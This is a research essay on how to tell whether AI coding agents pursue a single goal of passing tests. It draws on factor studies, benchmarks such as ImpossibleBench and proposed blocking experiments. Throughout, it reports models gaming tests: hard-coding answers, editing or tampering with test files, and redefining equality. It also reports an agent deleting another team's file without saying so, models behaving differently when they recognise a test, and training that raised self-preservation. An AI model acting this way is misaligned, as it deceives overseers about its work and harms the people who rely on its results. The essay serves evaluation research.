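The remaining features gave two factors for actions, which Zhao and colleagues call planful and deliberate, and four for language: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. A planful agent writes out its next action at almost every step, while a deliberate one uses more of each step to analyse its latest observation. The factors correlated only weakly with the models' scores on self-report personality questionnaires.

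The consistency filter suits the study's purpose of finding working styles that persist across tasks. It could harm a study of goals, because an agent may use one means only when another is unavailable. Suppose every coding agent edits the test file when it can and hard-codes only when the file is locked, which happens in 4 of 12 task types. Hard-coding then measures goal strength well in those 4 types but occurs only by accident in the other 8.

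The filter averages each behavior's correlations over all 66 pairs of task types. Hard-coding correlates at nearly 1 in the 6 pairs where both task types lock the file and at about zero in the other 60, so its average is 6/66 = 0.09 and the filter removes it. Editing measures the goal in 8 task types, which form 28 pairs, so its average is 28/66 = 0.42 and the filter keeps it. If half of the task types locked the file, each behavior would average 15/66 = 0.23 and the filter would remove both. A score that counts cheating by either means would correlate at nearly 1 in every pair.

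Zhao and colleagues first adjust every feature for the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. This adjustment corrects for hard-coding being more common in some tasks, but it can't restore differences between agents in tasks where none hard-codes.

They also repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. The two action factors reappeared every time with nearly the same loadings. But each repetition used the same filters, so this shows only that the factors are stable among the features that survive filtering. The removed features could still share a common cause.

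### Negative correlations between shares of a total

For some of the action features, a language model labeled short passages in each agent's record as one of ten kinds of behavior, such as planning, reasoning, retrieval or grounding, and Zhao and colleagues calculated each kind's share of the labeled passages. The ten shares always add up to 1, so they behave like activities that compete for a fixed amount of time. If all ten shares have the same variance, the mean correlation between pairs of them is −1/9.

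Suppose two agents each have 2 passages of grounding and 4 of other kinds. The first also has 4 passages of reasoning, and the second has 14. Grounding makes up 20 percent of the first agent's passages and 10 percent of the second's, although both did the same amount.

This may help explain the opposite signs in the results. Reasoning has loadings of 0.30 on the planful factor and 0.95 on the deliberate factor, while grounding has loadings of −0.39 and −0.72. Multiplying the loadings on each factor and adding the products gives an implied correlation of −0.80 between the two shares. Some of this correlation may reflect a real difference in working style, but we can't tell how much from the shares alone.

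The marking procedure could have added to the negative correlation. The language model could mark at most three passages per step, so marking another reasoning passage could leave no room for a grounding passage. Mistaking one kind for the other would also raise one share and lower the other. The model agreed poorly with a human annotator on 56 steps, with chance-corrected scores of 0.11 for grounding and 0.14 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. Negative correlations between shares are not evidence of substitution.

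### Raising one trait at a time

Factor analyses of existing systems can't show what happens to one behavior when another changes. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised one of 24 traits in a language model and measured how the others changed, which they call spillover. They raised the trait by four methods: instructions, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers in which a judge saw more of the trait. They used three models, though not every method on each.

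Spillover was common, but in a typical successful run the other traits changed only about a quarter as much as the target. Some changes were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and decreased agreeableness by 0.52, on a scale that stretches differences between scores near 0 and 100.

Hunter and colleagues then treated the altered versions of each model as a population and factored 19 of the traits. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance and were similar in all three models:

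| Factor | Traits with high loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk affinity, power-seeking, sycophancy |
| 2 | Agreeableness and caring about the user, as opposed to punitiveness |
| 3 | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics |

Self-preservation was again only weakly related to every factor, with average loadings of at most 0.07 in absolute value. Yet training for harmless traits raised it more often than it raised any other concerning trait, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised it by 1.10. A trait can therefore respond strongly to particular changes without belonging to a general factor.

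The study also tested whether spillover is symmetric, meaning that raising trait A changes trait B as much as raising B changes A. Predictions based on symmetry correlated with the actual spillover at 0.56 for GRPO but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning. A common cause does not guarantee symmetry, so the low correlation for supervised fine-tuning does not show that those traits lack a common cause.

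Suppose that training on trait A shifts a common cause η by Δ_A. Trait B then changes by λ_B Δ_A, while training on B changes A by λ_A Δ_B. If every training run shifts η by the same amount, the change in B depends only on B's loading and the change in A only on A's. Across all pairs of 24 traits with positive loadings, the two changes would correlate at −1/23, or about −0.04. But if training shifts η in proportion to the loading of the trained trait, both changes are proportional to λ_A λ_B and the effects are perfectly symmetric. Symmetry is therefore evidence about how training affects the common cause, and a lack of symmetry doesn't show that no common cause exists.

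The data for supervised fine-tuning partly fit the case of equal shifts. The average change in a trait across all other training runs, which Hunter and colleagues call drift, predicted the trait's spillover at 0.58, much better than symmetry did. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift pointed back toward the version from before its developer trained it to be an assistant. Fine-tuning on almost anything seemed to undo part of that earlier training, and a common cause of this kind is a side effect of training rather than a goal.

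Some effects were also stronger in one direction. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. One trait may influence the other directly, or the examples of spiteful answers may have contained power-seeking. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of training from those of the example answers. They also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

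Spillover between two substitutes would depend on what the training changed. Take an agent with a goal strength of 0.6 that divides its cheating equally between two means, and train it on examples of hard-coding:

| What training changes | Hard-coding per 100 problems | Editing per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 30 | 30 |
| Goal strength rises to 0.8 | 40 | 40 |
| Preference for hard-coding rises to 75 percent | 45 | 15 |

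The training raises hard-coding in both cases, but it also raises editing if it strengthened the goal and lowers editing if it changed only the preference. The study can't show which would happen because its 24 traits were not alternative means to one goal.

### Capability and shared training

A positive manifold can also arise because systems differ in capability or in how their developers trained them. Petrova and Burden compared their general factor with the research group Epoch AI's capability index. The correlation was 0.72 for the 19 systems with both scores, so capability accounts for about 52 percent of the variance in the factor.

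If capability is related to the behaviors only through the general factor, it also accounts for 52 percent of the average correlation of 0.54. Among equally capable systems, the average correlation would fall to about 0.36. The 52 percent is a rough estimate, because with 19 systems the share could plausibly be from 16 to 78 percent. The estimate also doesn't explain why capability and good behavior go together. More capable systems may better understand what a scenario requires, or the developers with the most resources may spend more on both capability and safety.

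Training could produce the remaining correlation without any common goal. Suppose half of a set of systems come from developers who train against both sycophancy and privacy violations, and these systems average 4.5 on each. The other half come from developers who train against neither, and these systems average 3 on each. Within each half, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Across all the systems, the scores correlate at 0.69, only because developers who train against one behavior also train against the other.

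Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across objectives could explain their general factor. Their results fit this explanation. The three lowest-scoring systems all came from one developer, Mistral, and closed systems averaged 4.05 compared with 3.41 for open ones. These differences don't establish the explanation, because a genuine general disposition to behave well would also produce them if some developers were better at instilling it.

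Hunter and colleagues found something similar in models' internal activity. In an earlier version of their experiment, they fine-tuned a model separately on each of 24 traits and measured how its average internal activations changed. In all 276 pairs of traits, the two changes pointed in broadly similar directions, even when the traits looked like opposites in behavior. A direction common to all the fine-tuned models accounted for about half the size of each change. After the researchers removed this direction, the apparent opposites were no more opposed than random pairs.

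Training trends can produce negative correlations too. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models scored higher on planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and lower on responsible (−0.68), the factor for writing as if working alongside the reader. If release date were the only link between these factors, their correlation would be 0.42 × −0.68 = −0.29. An analyst might conclude that planful behavior replaces responsible behavior, when the two had only changed over the same period.

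The judge may be another common cause in Petrova and Burden's data. It usually agreed with people about a conversation's score but rarely about which of the listed failures had occurred. If its scores partly reflect a general impression of the system, that impression will raise the correlations among all the behaviors.

### Cheating rates that pool all the means

Evaluators who only want to know how often an agent cheats can avoid many of these problems by counting all kinds of cheating together. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, does this for 20 models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This is a function-level score if the goal is taken to be finishing the task by illegitimate means. The table combines rates from the tracker with those for the Claude, Grok and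 Gemini 3.8 models in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. A model therefore can't lower its score by replacing one kind with another, but the score doesn't show which kind it used. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A developer would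 need a different fix for this than for a tampered scorer.

The average also hides differences between scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 percent, as does a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. The two Claude models could therefore have the same rate but behave quite differently. Checking this would require the rates for each scenario and each kind of cheating.

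Differences as large as those in the table would also make substitution hard to detect from separate scores. Suppose the eight rates are goal strengths and agents cheat in either of two ways, with the strong preferences used earlier. In the long run, the two behaviors would correlate at about 0.09, compared with −0.33 when goal strengths are spread evenly. The models' differences in how often they cheat outweigh their differences in how they cheat. The eight models include those with the highest and lowest rates of the twenty, so the effect may be smaller in the full set.

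A change in how models cheat can matter even when they cheat less often. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), models told not to cheat on a benchmark cheated less, but the cheating that remained shifted toward a different method.

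## How can a test battery tell substitution from the absence of a common goal?

If hard-coding and editing the test file are uncorrelated across a few dozen agents, they may be substitutes that serve the same goal, or they may share no goal. Testing more agents in the same way won't settle the question, because both explanations can produce the same correlation. An evaluator can learn more by changing which of these behaviors are available to an agent and how much reason it has to use them.

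### What each hypothesis predicts

A coding agent that sometimes hard-codes answers and sometimes edits the test file may have one goal, passing the tests, and use the two methods as substitutes. It may instead have two separate habits. Or "cheating" may be only a composite that summarizes what the agent did without implying why.

| Change to the test | One goal, two means | Separate habits | Composite that summarises conduct |
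|---|---|---|---|
| Block one means | The agent uses the other more | The other stays the same, so total cheating falls | The score falls unless the other behavior happens to rise |
| Remove the reason to pass | Both fall | Neither changes | The score falls only if the behaviors do |
| Strengthen the reason to pass | Total cheating rises | Neither changes | The score rises only if the behaviors do |
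| Offer one means at a time | The agent uses each more than when it has both | The agent uses each as often as before | Any result is possible |
| Observe for longer | The correlation across agents rises, unless they strongly prefer one means | The correlation stays near zero | The score becomes more precise, and the correlation can take any value |

The composite fits every possible result, so no experiment can refute it. The experiments can only show whether there is more to know about an agent than the composite summarizes.

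Longer observation is the weakest way to tell whether two behaviors serve one goal or are separate habits, because shared training can make separate habits correlate positively and strong preferences can keep substitutes negatively correlated. Blocking one of the behaviors avoids both problems.

### Functional response classes

Behavior analysts, who explain behavior by its consequences, have run blocking experiments on people for decades. Heinicke (2011), in *The Effects of Fixed-Time Reinforcement Schedules on Functional Response Classes*, defines a *response class* as all the behaviors that the same consequence maintains. For example, a student may get a teacher's attention by raising a hand, answering a question or kicking a classmate. If the teacher stops reacting to the kicking, the student may use another attention-getting behavior more often. Behavior analysts call this *response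 covariation*.

Heinicke describes an experiment in which Sprague and Horner (1992) compared treatments aimed at one problem behavior with treatments aimed at the whole class of problem behaviors. The participants were two adolescents with severe intellectual disabilities and several problem behaviors each. When Sprague and Horner blocked or reprimanded a single behavior, at least one of the others increased. When they rewarded an alternative behavior or gave help in advance with teaching tasks, all the problem behaviors decreased. The increase matches the prediction for blocking one means to a goal, and the decrease matches the prediction for removing the reason to pursue it. With only two participants, the experiment shows that this pattern can occur but not how often it does.

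Shukla and Albin (1996) found the same pattern in an adolescent whose problem behaviors brought escape from demands. Some were mild, such as pushing away task materials, and others were severe, such as kicking people. When the mild behaviors no longer brought escape, the severe ones became more frequent.

In these cases the researchers had to work out which behaviors belonged together. Shabani, Carr and Petursdottir (2009) avoided the problem by creating a response class in the laboratory. They gave young children three buttons that differed in how far away they were and how hard they were to press. When all three buttons earned a reward, three of the four children mostly pressed the easiest. When that button stopped earning a reward, most presses moved to the next easiest, and they moved back when the easiest button earned a reward again.

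Heinicke's own experiment tested something close to removing the reason for responding. Four participants could earn a reward through several responses, and Heinicke then delivered it at fixed times regardless of what they did. Someone who gets the reward anyway has little reason to work for it by any method. The treatment targeted only one response but generally reduced all of them.

Rapp and colleagues (2004) found less consistent results when they prevented children and adolescents with developmental disabilities from making their most frequent repetitive movement. Some participants made another movement more often, and some made another less often. Heinicke points out that Rapp and colleagues had not established that each person's movements served the same function, so some of the movements may never have been substitutes.

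A more direct test is to leave only one behavior that works. *Progressive applications of extinction procedures to assess response class membership* (Warner, 2018) used this test with some participants, withholding the usual consequence from every problem behavior except the most worrying one. Across the whole study, the most worrying behavior depended on the same consequences as the milder ones for nine of ten participants, and the tenth case was inconclusive. *Toward Accurate Inferences of Response Class Membership* (Warner, Hanley and colleagues, 2019) reports the same figures. Such tests can be slow and dangerous with people, since they may provoke self-injury or aggression. With a coding agent, an evaluator can run them in an isolated environment for little more than the cost of computing.

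Grouping behaviors into a response class implies that they have the same consequence, not that they serve an inner goal. Many behavior analysts would accept that a student's behaviors all bring attention without adding that the student has a goal of getting it. The weaker claim about consequences may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to predict whether an agent will switch to another means.

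### The argument for perturbation tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should study AI agents as scientists study other behaving systems, by observing them, perturbing their environment and interpreting what changes. In one of their examples, two debugging agents pass every test and so get the same score, although one hard-codes the failing cases and the other repairs the underlying bug.

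They state the problem formally. Let M be an evaluation metric and φ (phi) the property an evaluator cares about. M does not identify φ if two agents, π_A and π_B, can have the same value of M but differ in φ. A behavioral test adds a measure B such that

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B)

In the earlier logit example, the rate of hard-coding with both means available is a metric M that doesn't identify the goal. The rate with the test file locked is a candidate for B, but it doesn't fully meet the definition. An agent that has the goal of passing but can't work out how to hard-code would also show no increase in hard-coding, so B needs a separate check of ability.

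Cherep and colleagues recommend building controlled interventions into realistic environments. In earlier work, Cherep and others intercepted the web pages that shopping agents saw and changed prices, ratings and other details. The agents were far more sensitive to these changes than human shoppers were. Recording only whether the agents completed a purchase would not have revealed this difference.

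Cherep and colleagues expect some critics to prefer studying an agent's internal workings. They reply that findings about internal mechanisms are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across environments, and that behavioral and internal studies can help each other. Their reply is reasonable for substitution, since a blocking test can show that an agent switches between means without showing whether or how it represents the goal.

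### A battery for the coding agent

If a test battery gives an agent ordinary programming problems and locks the test file on some of them, the agent might respond by solving those problems honestly, which also makes the tests pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log but instead copied them from a file it found that already contained the answers. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 extracted the identifiers from the log. An evaluator who counted only cheating would have seen it disappear and might have concluded that o3 had no goal of getting a good score.

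The battery therefore needs problems that a program can't pass if it follows the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such problems by altering a test so that it contradicts the written specification. The instructions give the specification priority, so any program that passes violates the instructions. For the coding agent, one test in each problem has a wrong expected answer, and hard-coding means writing the program to return that answer for that test's input.

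The evaluator can block each shortcut separately. Locking the test file prevents editing. To block hard-coding, the testing script can randomly choose which test expects a wrong answer each time it runs, so the agent can't know in advance which answer to hard-code. To remove the reason to cheat, the evaluator can correct the faulty test and leave both shortcuts open. A program that solves the problem correctly will then pass, provided the problem is easy enough for the agent to solve. The evaluator also doesn't have to tell the agent that the results don't matter and hope it believes this.

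The table gives the expected rates of hard-coding and editing for the two agents in the logit example.

| Condition | Agent with one goal | Agent with two habits |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 47% hard-coding, 47% editing | 47% hard-coding, 47% editing |
| Hard-coding alone | 88% hard-coding | 47% hard-coding |
| Editing alone | 88% editing | 47% editing |
| Neither shortcut | No passes | No passes |
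| Both shortcuts, no reason to cheat | Close to 0% for each | 47% hard-coding, 47% editing |

The condition with neither shortcut checks the battery itself, because an agent that passes has found a means that the evaluator did not list.

Every run starts with a fresh copy of the agent and gets several scores. The evaluator records separately whether the final submission passes, whether it relies on hard-coding, and whether it relies on an edited test file. Failed attempts need their own score, because an agent that tries to edit a locked file is still pursuing the goal. Recording unrelated activities, such as writing documentation, also helps, since an agent with time to spare may do more of everything.

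Automatic detection is easiest when the evaluator has planted the shortcuts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general method for embedding shortcuts in an environment so that a program can determine whether an agent used them. Thaman's benchmark also applies fixed rules to logs of commands and files, and sorts exploits into six categories. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false positives and no missed exploits.

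When a run falls into several categories, Thaman records all of them and picks a primary one by a fixed order of precedence. A substitution test needs all the recorded categories, not just the primary one. Suppose an agent edits the test file whenever it can and always hard-codes, and editing takes precedence. The primary category would be editing in every run with both shortcuts available, and would change to hard-coding in every run once the file was locked. This would look like perfect substitution, although the agent hard-coded just as often as before.

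### How many runs the battery needs

With 30 runs in each condition, the agent with a goal should hard-code about 14 times when both shortcuts are available and about 26 times when the test file is locked. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 30 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 30) ≈ 0.109

The difference of 0.41 is therefore about 3.8 standard errors, which would very rarely occur by chance. Each agent has 150 runs in total, 30 in each of five conditions.

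The two rates are easier to separate in this example because the agent cheats so often. The next table repeats the calculation for agents that cheat less, and its last column gives the number of runs needed to separate the rates by 3.8 standard errors.

| Agent | Hard-coding, both shortcuts | Hard-coding, file locked | Standard errors apart with 30 runs | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
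| Cheats on 94% of problems | 47% | 88% | 3.8 | 30 |
| Cheats on 60%, perfect substitutes | 30% | 60% | 2.4 | 72 |
| Cheats on 60%, ordinary logit | 30% | 43% | 1.0 | about 400 |
| Cheats on 4%, perfect substitutes | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | about 2,100 |

Some of the best current models cheat on about 4 percent of runs in Gray Swan's tests. To study substitution in such models, an evaluator would need either thousands of runs or problems on which they cheat more often.

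The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. If the 30 runs consist of ten attempts at each of three problems, and attempts at the same problem correlate at 0.2, the 30 runs carry as much information as 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 11, independent runs. A better design uses 30 different problems and gives the agent the same 30 in every condition.

### Experiments on AI systems that come close

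ImpossibleBench has most of the parts of a substitution experiment. Zhong and colleagues altered 349 software-engineering tasks and 103 programming problems in two ways. The one-off change makes one test expect a wrong answer. The conflicting change adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They sorted successful cheating into four types: modifying the tests, special-casing them (much like hard-coding), redefining comparisons so that wrong answers count as equal, and recording extra information so that the same input can give different outputs.

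On the conflicting software tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four types of cheating in more than 14 percent of the runs in which they cheated. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in more than 79 percent of theirs. Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only, which was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but other types of cheating continued.

The reported results don't include rates for each type of cheating with read-only tests, so they don't show whether other types increased. They do suggest that other types didn't fully replace test modification in Opus 4.1. With full access to the tests, that model cheated on 50 percent of the conflicting tasks. If at most 21 percent of its cheating used other methods, those methods accounted for at most about 10 percent of the conflicting tasks. With read-only tests, cheating would fall to about that level or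 lower if there were no substitution, and stay at 50 percent if substitution were complete. A rate in between would indicate partial substitution.

The read-only condition also did not fully block test editing, because Zhong and colleagues enforced it by reversing any changes to the tests during scoring. An agent that edited the tests without realising the edit would have no effect had no reason to try anything else.

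The two kinds of altered test also allow an accidental comparison. Special-casing, in which a program returns a stored answer for each input, can pass the one-off tests. It can't pass the conflicting tests, because they require two different outputs for the same input. OpenAI's models special-cased most of the time on the one-off tasks, but spread their cheating over all four types on the conflicting tasks. We would expect this if the types were substitutes, though GPT-5's total cheating rate also fell, from 76 to 54 percent. The other types may have been too difficult to replace special-casing completely, or GPT-5 may have recognised the contradiction more easily and stopped.

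Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help when they found an error in a task. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. An agent with a strong goal of passing should have ignored this option, so most of GPT-5's cheating probably didn't come from such a goal. But the instructions told agents to use the option, and GPT-5 may simply have followed them.

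The closest experiment to blocking one means at a time comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B by reinforcement learning on programming problems whose tests had three weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before a failure registered, or add a file that changed how the tests ran. When about 40 percent of the model's solutions were exploits, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training with two of the three weaknesses repaired. After 60 more steps, the results were:

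| Weakness left open | Solutions that exploited it |
|---|---|
| Objects equal to anything | 61% |
| Added file | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

With all three weaknesses open, exploits together levelled off at about 65 percent of solutions. If each solution used only one exploit, at most one of the three could have reached 49 percent. In that case, at least two became more common because the others had stopped working.

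This may not be substitution, because the model was still learning. Training stopped rewarding two of the exploits and continued to reward the third, so the third would have grown even if the model had three unrelated habits. To tell these explanations apart, Beigi and colleagues could have tested the copied model with two weaknesses repaired and no further training. An immediate rise in the remaining exploit would be much better evidence that the model was already pursuing a common goal.

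They also removed the reason to cheat by switching to a complete set of tests that exploits could not pass. Exploits fell from 40 to 6 percent of solutions within 20 steps. When they restored the weak tests 60 steps later, the model took 22 steps to reach 25 percent, compared with 164 the first time. The model had evidently kept much of what it had learned, so a low rate of cheating when there is no reason to cheat is poor evidence that the tendency is gone.

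Thaman's results show that substitution can be small or absent. Across 13 models, restricting access and closing other shortcuts reduced the exploit rate from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing task success. But these tasks had honest solutions, and agents may have turned to those instead.

### What can spoil a blocking experiment

The agent may infer from a locked file that the evaluator disapproves of cheating in general. It might then hard-code less, which would hide any substitution. In the logit example, a warning that reduced total cheating from 94 to 64 percent when both shortcuts were available would reduce hard-coding from 88 to 47 percent when the file was locked. That is exactly the rate expected from two separate habits.

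Warning effects of this size are plausible. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of conflicting programming problems with a loose prompt but on 1 percent with a strict one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it during training but did not prevent it. Something similar may have happened in a behavior analysis case described in an abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club. When researchers blocked a repetitive behavior in a woman with autism, she also used leisure items less. From this decrease alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether the blocking had discouraged her more generally.

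The evaluator can lock an unrelated file while leaving both shortcuts open. If cheating falls, the lock itself acts as a warning. Using restrictions that are common in software work and keeping the instructions the same in every condition also help.

The alternative may also be too hard for the agent. An evaluator can test this by telling the agent to use each shortcut in a separate run. If it can edit files but not hard-code, its failure to switch is not evidence about its goals. Difficulty can matter even when the agent can use both, just as the children in the button experiment moved to the next easiest button and not to the hardest.

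A third danger is that the evaluator's list of means is incomplete. If the agent responds to the locked file with a shortcut that no detector covers, the evaluator will see less cheating and no substitution. Heinicke notes that some members of a response class may never appear while another member works well. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) shows this in AI systems. One language model looks for ways to pass a benchmark without solving the task, a second repairs each weakness, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. Each repair led the first model to exploits that had not appeared before. Because that model was instructed to cheat, its persistence isn't evidence that it had a goal of its own. The same procedure could still help an evaluator list the available means before testing other agents.

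Contradictory tests reduce this danger because any pass counts as cheating, whatever the method. They don't reveal an unlisted shortcut that the agent tried unsuccessfully, and a program written without cheating may occasionally pass by accident. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, a few programs still passed, mostly because the agents had written them to accept unexpected cases.

The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Beigi and colleagues cite research showing that capable models can do this and adapt their behavior. Suppose the agent with a goal recognises half of its runs as tests and never cheats in those. Its rates of hard-coding fall to 23 percent with both shortcuts available and 44 percent with the file locked. With 30 runs per condition, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors. If a locked file makes recognition more likely, the difference could disappear.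 Realistic tasks help, so Thaman's prompts describe only the work and don't mention evaluation. But contradictory tests may look suspicious, so it's worth repeating part of the battery on ordinary problems that are too hard for the agent to solve honestly.

Even a clear rise in hard-coding when the test file is locked may not come from a common goal. The agent could have two separate habits, editing the test file and hard-coding, that are both triggered by a failing test. If it edits the file first, the test passes and nothing triggers hard-coding. If the file is locked, the test keeps failing until the agent hard-codes. The habits would then replace each other just as two means to a goal do. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator can block both familiar shortcuts and add a new one that the agent is unlikely to have met in training. An agent with only the two habits would have no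 reason to use the new shortcut, whereas an agent that wants to pass the test should use it if it finds it.
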